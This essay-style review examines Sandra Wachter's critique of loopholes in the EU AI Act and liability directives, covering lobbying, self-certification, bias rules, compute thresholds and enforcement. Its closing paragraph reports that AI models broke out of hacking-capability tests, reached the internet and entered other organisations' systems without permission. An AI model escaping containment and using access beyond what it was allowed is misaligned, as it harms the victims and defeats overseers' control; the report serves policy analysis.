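# Sandra Wachter on loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI liability directives

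## The essay, the three laws and the lobbying over the AI Act

*Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* is an essay by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on how the European Union regulates artificial intelligence. The Yale Journal of Law & Technology published it in the summer of 2024, around the time the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force. Wachter is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute and Humboldt Professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, according to the Oxford institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*.

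Wachter argues that lobbying by large technology companies and EU member states weakened the Act. She says the resulting law relies on companies to check themselves, gives the authorities weak means of investigating them, and exempts much of what business and the state do with AI. The EU was also working on two laws about compensation, which Wachter expects to miss most of the harm that AI does. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but mostly not discrimination, invasion of privacy or the refusal of a loan by a faulty system. She still calls the lawmakers' efforts "very laudable" and ends by proposing fixes, several of which the European Commission, the EU's executive, could make without a new law.

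### The three laws in mid-2024

The AI Act is a regulation, a form of EU law that applies directly in all 27 member states. The two liability laws are directives, which set goals that each country must pass its own laws to meet, so the details can vary across the EU.

Of the three laws, only the AI Act was complete when Wachter wrote. The Product Liability Directive revises a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and extends it to software makers. The European Parliament had approved the text in March 2024, but it had not yet been formally adopted. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

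The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market. It places fewer on the deployer, who uses the system at work. If an employer buys software to sort job applications, the firm that built it is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Either can be a public body, and either can be based outside the EU if the system affects people inside it.

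The Act's duties vary with a system's purpose. With some exceptions, it prohibits a short list of uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour or inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are those that form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or are used in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. They are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before selling them. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other systems carry none of these duties.

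This scheme depends on a system's purpose, and the large models behind chatbots have no single purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than a set amount of computation, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

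### From the first draft to the final text

The draft that the Commission published in April 2021 contained none of those rules for general-purpose models. Under EU procedure, the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates the Council's position to December 2022 and the Parliament's to June 2023. The two then negotiated with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues.

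ChatGPT came out when the Council was a week from finishing its text, according to Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The Council applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to go much further and class as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the position the Parliament adopted that June did not automatically class these systems as high-risk, but it required every provider of a "foundation model" to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

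By October the negotiators were discussing tiers, with independent audits for the most capable models. Then France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for these models altogether. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collected the press reports, the three wanted codes of conduct instead, with sanctions only after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of the failures. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Wachter writes that the three governments threatened to vote down the whole Act.

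The governments' stated reason was competition. Many hoped that Mistral AI, a French start-up only months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha would rival OpenAI and Microsoft. Strict rules, the governments said, would stifle both companies, deepen Europe's dependence on the United States and entrench the American firms.

The other fight was over police use of biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or bodies or sort them into groups. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the Act's exclusion of security and defence must stay "at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the military, and eight other governments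 later spoke in support. A year later, France wrote to the Council to defend searches for people by their religious or political expression, such as a badge, where the person had a part in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Wachter suggests that the 2024 Paris Olympics may have influenced France's position, since the government planned to use AI to detect threats there. The final Act excludes national security and allows police some biometric sorting that it forbids to others.

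The negotiators faced a deadline because Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, which steers legislation, only until the end of December 2023. Wachter writes that the Spanish feared their Belgian successors would shelve the Act. Maggiore and colleagues instead report concern about the 2024 European elections and the Hungarian presidency that would follow Belgium's. The last round began on 6 December and took about 36 hours of bargaining. One official present recalled that the negotiators were exhausted and reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning.

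The Commission welcomed the political agreement on 9 December 2023. Wachter gives this date correctly when she discusses biometrics, but her chapter on general-purpose models puts the agreement in October, before the three governments began their campaign. That must be a mistake, because in October the negotiators had agreed in principle on one part of the high-risk rules and were still arguing about models. France continued to dispute the rules on police biometrics after the December deal. The Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March 2024, and the final regulation is dated 13 June.

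In late February, between the deal and the vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. In Wachter's view, the EU had lost on both counts, because it had weakened its rules for the sake of an independent European competitor that was now less independent.

### How much of this was lobbying?

Wachter's evidence on lobbying is largely journalism, above all Luca Bertuzzi's reports for the news site Euractiv. She is sometimes more careful in the body of the essay than in the abstract, where she attributes self-certification and the wide exemptions to lobbying. When she asks why providers need no official approval before they declare a system not to be high-risk, she acknowledges that a link to lobbying "remains speculative at this point".

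Academics have since taken up the general charge. Robinson (2026), in *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms*, reported on a study by researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon. They found patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve an industry instead of the citizens they should protect. For a single law, though, the important details are who asked for what, when they asked, and whether they got it.

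The companies had access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, or two-thirds, up from 56 percent in the years 2019 to 2022. In meetings at the top of the Commission, their share for the whole of 2023 was 78 percent. These figures don't measure what effect the meetings had. PYMNTS noted that the group found no data on lobbying meetings with the Council, where the decisive turn came.

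Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the European start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company called for rules on the applications of AI but not on the models, and the German government adopted the same position. The main lobbyist for Mistral, another European start-up, was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had called for more regulation while in office. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Macron. Stanislas Polu, whose start-up Dust was there too, marvelled afterwards that he could say something one week and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next. The heads of Aleph Alpha and Mistral were both happy with the final text, which Mistral's Arthur Mensch called "perfectly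 manageable".

Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, compared successive drafts with companies' position papers and lobbying records. Wang concluded that EU lawmakers resisted the American multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only after European start-ups joined the lobbying. The start-ups had influence with their own governments, their information seemed more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence. This is a bachelor's thesis from Peking University and should be given weight accordingly. But it does explain why Microsoft and OpenAI had less success arguing for regulating applications instead of the technology than Aleph Alpha, a European company that made the same argument much later.

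Corporate Europe Observatory attributes more influence to the Americans than Wang does. It says a burst of American lobbying in March 2023 led the Parliament to retreat that spring from high-risk status for all general-purpose systems to lighter duties on some. The timing fits and is most of the evidence for this claim, but some conservative members had objected to the stricter plan independently.

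Comparing the companies' written demands, which the group obtained from the Swedish government, with the final Act is a firmer check, and it shows mixed success despite the companies' extensive access. Microsoft wanted references to independent experts removed, and the Act does let providers of the most capable models run their own tests. Google wanted negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models, but the Act includes it. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed disclosure of copyrighted training material, but providers must now publish a summary of what they trained on. Google and Microsoft also wanted transparency duties to cover only deepfakes, or only images, audio and video, but the Act also requires chatbots to be identified as AI.

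The governments also had their own reasons to favour light rules. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and he had good reason to believe it. A government that wants a national champion will tend to make the same arguments as a company that wants light rules, so it is hard to tell from outside which influenced the other. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing of Mistral's deal with Microsoft fits that suspicion, but it is just as consistent with Mistral being a young company that needed money and servers.

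The word "lobbying" seems wrong for the member states' role in the biometrics rules. Wachter applies it to them as well as to companies, but they sit in the Council, which is half of the EU's legislature. France was bargaining there over powers for its own police. The French delegation also made a commercial argument, warning in November 2023 that companies might move to regions with less concern for fundamental rights. But the push for the exemptions came from governments that wanted to use the technology.

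Mazzini's explanation is that lawmakers acted in haste. Alarmed by ChatGPT and with mandates ending in the spring of 2024, they added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law that had not been designed for them. Silicon Continent repeats this account but, unlike Wachter, considers the Act far too strict. Her university's announcement of the essay, *The global implications of the limitations and loopholes*, also cites "political timing pressures" alongside lobbying. Haste is a good explanation of why the section fits so badly with the rest, but not of why the rules for most models became lighter between June and December 2023. The most likely cause of that change remains pressure from the start-ups and their governments.

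Whether the Act was "watered down" also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The final rules on general-purpose models are weaker than the Parliament's position of June 2023 but stricter than the Commission's draft of 2021, which had no special rules for them. The Parliament also won rights for individuals that the first draft lacked, and Wachter welcomes them. People can complain to the authority that supervises the market and demand an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects them. The Act also guarantees a judicial remedy against the authority's actions.

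The 2021 draft is not a neutral baseline, however. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes how technology companies pressed for self-assessment of high-risk systems while the Commission was still writing its proposal, and how industry representatives dominated the expert group that advised it. If lobbying explains why most providers of high-risk systems now check their own compliance, it probably had that effect before the public negotiation began. The Parliament, usually the stricter of the two legislators, then proposed a further loophole, letting providers judge for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

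## Banned and high-risk systems that developers assess themselves

Article 5 of the AI Act sets out its bans, but Wachter finds the word "prohibited" somewhat misleading because several of the bans have wide exceptions. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places unless they strictly need it for certain objectives. No one may use AI to predict solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime, but police may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime. Companies in the EU may also keep selling banned systems to other countries, which the negotiators discussed stopping but did not.

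Wachter wants full bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in criminal justice, and a wide ban on emotion detection. She argues partly from accuracy, writing that remote biometric identification returns false matches "some 80 percent of the time", a figure from the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The figure is the share of police facial recognition alerts that pointed to the wrong person. If cameras scan 10,000 passers-by and raise ten alerts, eight of them false, then 80 percent of the alerts are wrong, but the software has misidentified fewer than one passer-by in a thousand. The share of false alerts should matter to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, but it is weak evidence about the technology in general because it depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. Her objection that such systems threaten privacy and protest would apply even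 if they were perfectly accurate.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, extended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers systems made for that purpose, as well as general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the change came while several European regulators were investigating AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from X's Grok tool. The Omnibus did not change the rules on predictive policing, police biometrics or emotion recognition, the areas that concerned Wachter.

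### The high-risk list and the way out of it

Below the bans, the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Wachter considers this list too short and would add AI in the media, recommender systems, scientific research, most of finance and insurance, chatbots and pricing algorithms. She says the Commission could do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. That would work for only some of her additions, because Article 7 lets the Commission add uses within the eight existing areas but not new areas. More kinds of insurance might fit under essential private services, which already include life and health insurance. Scientific research does not clearly fit any of the eight areas, so adding it would probably require an ordinary law. The Omnibus added no uses to the list.

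A system with a listed use is not always high-risk. In the 2021 draft it would have been, but the Parliament and the Council added what lawyers call a filter, against the advice of the Parliament's own legal office. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a provider can treat its system as not high-risk if any one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
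- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

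Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Recruitment is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk unless the filter applies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is doing more than preparation, and requiring human involvement is not enough to exempt it. The tool is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the decision. The profiling rule leads to the same result by itself, because the tool uses personal data to judge how well someone would do a job. The guidelines also class a nearly identical tool, which gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates, as high-risk.

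A tool that only schedules interviews, by contrast, has no influence on who gets the job. The guidelines cover tools that relate to or affect the substance of recruitment, so a scheduler may fall outside the listed use altogether. Paul, Weiss reads them as excluding administrative tools that neither limit access to jobs nor cause discrimination. If a scheduler does fall within the listed use, the exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably applies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, which is not required if the product falls outside the listed use.

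Small changes in design can determine whether a system is high-risk. A scheduler that offered the best slots to the applicants it expected to succeed would be evaluating people, and so would be high-risk. If the company sold the scheduler and the ranking tool as one product, the European Commission would treat them as a single system, unless the scheduler was genuinely separable. Under the guidelines, software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself.

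Wachter calls the four exemptions "very vague and far reaching". That seems too strong, at least for hiring, because software that judges applicants, borrowers or students will usually be profiling them, which rules out the exemptions. But her worry about vagueness remains unresolved. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't release a draft until May. The guidelines were still in draft in late July, and even the final version would not bind the courts.

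Wachter's objection to the procedure is stronger. A provider that judges its system not to be high-risk writes down its assessment and can start selling without waiting for approval. The authorities see the document only if they ask for it, and Wachter doubts that they will have the time or money to check many. They can reclassify a system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but only if they notice the system.

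The EU's public database, where providers must register the systems they exempt, is the main aid to noticing unjustified exemptions. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council kept it after the EU's data protection authorities objected, but shortened the entries. The earlier wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026), does not. A journalist who looks up a hiring tool can now learn that its maker thinks it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. This strengthens Wachter's 2024 complaint that the public could not see these assessments.

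The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect, by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms. The Office can inspect premises and demand access to the systems. A national authority still oversees a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

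### Standards and the CE mark

The provider of the ranking tool cannot use the filter, so it must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These call for accuracy, human oversight and good data in general terms, mostly without giving numbers. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. A provider may show compliance some other way, but one that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law.

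According to Wachter, industry representatives make up most of the relevant working groups. Civil society organisations attend as observers, without votes and sometimes without the right to speak. She acknowledges that the Act tells the standards bodies to seek balanced representation. She also objects that, even with better representation, bodies used to technical questions would have to decide what makes a good explanation or how much disparity between groups is acceptable. Wachter thinks an elected legislature should decide these questions, and she expects the standards to avoid them.

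So far the more immediate problem is that the standards are late. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. The Commission had wanted the new deadlines to depend on when the standards were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, providers will have to work out for themselves what the law requires.

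The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight listed areas, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and confirms that it developed the product as documented. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the system and sells it. Wachter objects that companies end up certifying their compliance with rules "they have written for themselves".

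Self-certification is less unusual in the EU than Wachter implies. Several product laws let manufacturers skip an outside check if they have followed all the relevant standards, and the AI Act itself refers to such laws. AI is different because its tests are less settled. A kettle manufacturer can check the insulation against an agreed voltage, and a rival or an inspector can repeat the check, but there is no agreed equivalent for testing whether a ranking of job applicants is fair.

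Wachter writes that third-party assessment is no longer mandatory for biometric systems, the eighth area, which is only partly right. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows that providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. If neither exists, a notified body (an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products) must carry out the assessment.

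Wachter contradicts herself on whether outside assessment could become compulsory for the other seven areas. In Part I of the essay, she writes that the binding text provides no way to require it. In Part IV, she recommends requiring it and says the Commission can do so by delegated act. Part IV is correct, because Article 43(6) gives the Commission this power and the Omnibus kept it.

The Commission has not used this power, and probably won't soon. Before acting, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Nobody will have experience of internal control under the Act until the duties begin in December 2027. If the Commission does act, the Parliament or the Council could still block the change.

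### Bias without a threshold

The lack of an agreed test matters most in Article 10, the Act's main provision on data and bias. It requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine the data for possible bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. But the Act does not define bias or specify how to measure it, what level is acceptable, or what a provider should do about bias it cannot remove.

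The choice of fairness measure can decide the result. One test of the ranking tool would be whether it shortlists the same share of women as of men. Another would make the same comparison only among applicants whom past recruiters rated as good. If the recruiters underrated women, the tool can underrate them too and still pass the second test, which relies on the recruiters' ratings being correct. In earlier work, Wachter and her colleagues compared 20 popular fairness metrics with European and British non-discrimination law and concluded that 13 fell short. She says one reason is that researchers developed most such tests in the United States, where the law is different. This is an academic reading of the law, not a court ruling, but if it is right, a company could follow good research practice and still break EU law without knowing it.

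Even a suitable metric can produce bad results, because it may not reflect how a developer closes a gap. Suppose software finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group of patients and 70 of every 100 in another. The developer could improve the software for the second group, which might take better data and a lot of work, or make it worse for the first group until it finds 70 in each. The metric would then show perfect equality, but with 100 cancers in each group, the software would find 140 instead of 160, and the second group would have gained nothing. Wachter calls this "leveling down". Article 10 does not rule it out, and the Act's separate accuracy requirement also sets no numerical threshold.

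Wachter proposes reversing the burden of proof. The law would presume that every dataset and model is biased, and providers would have to show otherwise by running consistent tests and publishing a summary for the people affected. The Omnibus amended Article 10 without reversing the burden, but it did make testing easier. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Now deployers and the makers of other systems can too, under strict conditions. This removes an obstacle, because it is hard to tell whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The new permission does not oblige anyone to test, and it does not specify a metric.

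Wachter wanted the harmonised standards to require the tests and their publication, which may still be possible while the standards are unfinished. Her choice is odd because she thinks the standards bodies lack the expertise and legitimacy for such questions. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 10. Those guidelines look like a better place to specify which tests are acceptable, though they could not change the burden of proof.

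Article 27 requires some deployers to make their own fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and other companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that bought the ranking tool would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket would not. Wachter is therefore right that most private employers are exempt, although her statement that the duty leaves out employment and education is too broad, because it covers public employers and state schools.

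She also questions whether these assessments are much use outside the public sector, since fundamental rights limit the state and generally do not bind companies. This matters less for hiring, because EU equality law already forbids private employers to discriminate. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they make under data protection law. It also confirms that national equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through the market authority. That access may be more useful to a rejected applicant than the employer's assessment.

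### The complaint that the rules demand too much

Other critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, argue instead that the high-risk rules are too demanding for providers. The 2021 draft was easy to criticize because it required datasets to be complete and free of errors, which no large dataset is. The final Act requires this only to "the best extent possible". A small firm with one hiring product must still set up risk management, keep detailed records, arrange for human oversight and monitor the product after sale.

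This complaint can be reconciled with Wachter's. When a duty is vague, conscientious companies spend money on lawyers to guess what it means, while careless ones can sign the declaration and hope that nobody checks. Clear thresholds for bias would help conscientious companies and make careless ones easier to catch.

Lawmakers have responded more to the complaint about burdens than to Wachter's. The European Parliament and Council wrote that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They simplified the paperwork for "small mid-cap" firms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. They also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for the eight listed areas, due to begin in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated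 products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The delay also extends an exemption already in the Act to more systems. A system on the market before the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly after that. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and keep using it without the provider ever carrying out the self-assessment that Wachter considers too weak. How long that could last depends on what counts as a significant change and how often the provider redesigns the tool.

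## General-purpose models and the Act's reach beyond Europe

The postponement of the high-risk duties did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must meet basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, with one exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights (the numbers the model learned in training), do not have to prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model.

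If the law classifies a model as having systemic risk, the model loses that exemption and its provider must also test and protect it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the tests must reflect the state of the art and include attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the protection must extend to the hardware the model runs on.

### What the compute threshold catches

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six arises because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction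 and about four more when training corrects the model.

Two models from 2024 illustrate the calculation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives those for its Chinese rival. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the calculation uses the smaller number.

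| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama's training compute is almost four times the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, while DeepSeek-V3's is a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, and DeepSeek-V3 did better on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions (59 percent against 51).

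Wachter had predicted this in mid-2024, when she wrote that much smaller models would soon rival GPT-4 and called computation "unworkable" as a proxy for danger or capability. She also argued that smaller models produce bias and misinformation too, as Aleph Alpha's did, and that the compute threshold gives providers a reason to train to just below it without making their models any safer. She added that nobody had explained how the threshold applies to distillation, in which a provider uses a large model to train a smaller one.

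The Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total. When a small model is distilled from a large one, running the large model to produce training data therefore adds to the small model's total. The Act's text does not settle whether the computation used to train the large model also counts, though that amount is usually far larger.

Wachter's objection about bias is harder to judge. Article 3 defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, a fault that every chatbot shares falls under other rules. But the preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, which gives her objection some support.

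Her account overstates how decisive the threshold is. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10²⁵ only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model below the threshold still belongs in the stricter group if it has such capabilities, and the Commission can designate one whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output. A provider that stays just below the threshold may therefore still have the stricter duties.

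The annex also covers the number of users, which Wachter wanted to make a separate test. Once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the annex presumes only that it has a high impact on the market, which is one of several factors in assessing systemic risk. Wachter reads the annex as presuming systemic risk itself at that point. The Commission's research service has taken up the idea of a user test, publishing an outside study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025).

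These other routes could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, but only if the provider recognises that its model is among the most capable or the Commission makes a decision about that particular model. The gap matters most for open models, because the provider of an openly licensed model below the threshold has to produce only a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to measure, and it has tracked capability fairly well. They would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and proper evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk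 is uncertain and changing quickly. Compute still seems right as a first filter, because a regulator needs to know which developers to contact before a model exists, when there are no user numbers or test scores. But the filter missed DeepSeek-V3, so regulators also need a working way to catch the models it misses.

The compute threshold also covers far more models than it did. Wachter thought it covered only GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1. The research group Epoch AI found more than 30 by June 2025, as reported in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025). Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

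This makes her proposal to lower the threshold unlikely to succeed. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but it says the purpose of doing so is to continue "to single out the most advanced models", which suggests raising it. The Commission has also mentioned adding further thresholds, which would suit her better. The Omnibus left the threshold at 10²⁵.

### Lead in the well

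Wachter's main complaint is that the Act mostly requires providers to disclose information, and a different threshold would not change that. She compares it to a village whose well contains a lot of lead. The authorities tell each household how toxic the water is and let them fit filters if they wish, but do not clean it. Providers must likewise document how their models perform, but the Act sets no minimum level of performance. She wants the law to set acceptable levels and make providers meet them.

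The comparison is unfair in one respect, because lead is harmful whatever the water is for, while an invented fact may be harmless in a short story but dangerous in a prescription. That is a reason to set limits by use, as the Act tries to do for high-risk systems. Wachter's point is stronger where the company building a product can't fix the fault. A small firm, for example, can filter a model's answers but usually can't retrain the model.

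The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, partly addresses Wachter's criticism. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds it. This goes beyond disclosure, but it still lets providers set their own limits.

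The ban on sexual deepfakes comes closer to what Wachter wanted. The Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images, and suggests cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The ban requires a result, but it sets no numerical threshold and covers only one kind of harm.

Wachter's second example is energy use. Providers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but the Act doesn't cap it or require them to reduce it. She writes that the energy AI needs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That figure seems to come from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which measured the computation used in the largest training runs. Energy use rose by less because chips became more efficient.

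Wachter hoped that harmonised standards would require cuts in energy use. So far the changes have been about measurement. The Code's documentation form includes the energy used in training. Providers give this information to the authorities but need not publish it, and the Commission can prescribe how to calculate it. By August 2028 the Commission must review progress on energy-efficiency standards and consider binding measures.

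Wachter also objected that companies that build products on general-purpose AI models, and those that use the products, have too few duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes as non-binding, clarify who is responsible but add little to these companies' duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider that puts its own model into a product must meet the rules for both.

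A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. Hardly any firm that adapts the model will come near that amount.

### Who sees the risk evaluations

Providers of the most capable models must test them, but Wachter objects that the tests can stay internal. She says the authorities hear only about serious incidents, after the harm has happened. She prefers the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to undergo outside audits and give approved researchers access to their data.

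Wachter overstates the secrecy in her main text, as she partly acknowledges in her footnotes. Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation, including evaluation results, without waiting for an incident. The Commission must request it, though, and the public has no similar right.

Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before release. The report must describe the evaluations and explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable. It must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only if this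 is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code also asks providers to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the provider looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. Outside testing is now the default for signatories, which is progress towards what Wachter wanted. But the provider chooses the evaluators, and the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

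The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. It may do so to check compliance when a provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* adds the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and its *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wachter's essay gives little attention to these strong investigative powers, though they do not amount to the regular audits she proposed.

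The first cases may open soon. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that models had broken out of tests of their hacking ability, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the victims were the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms, and that formal investigations could open as early as December.

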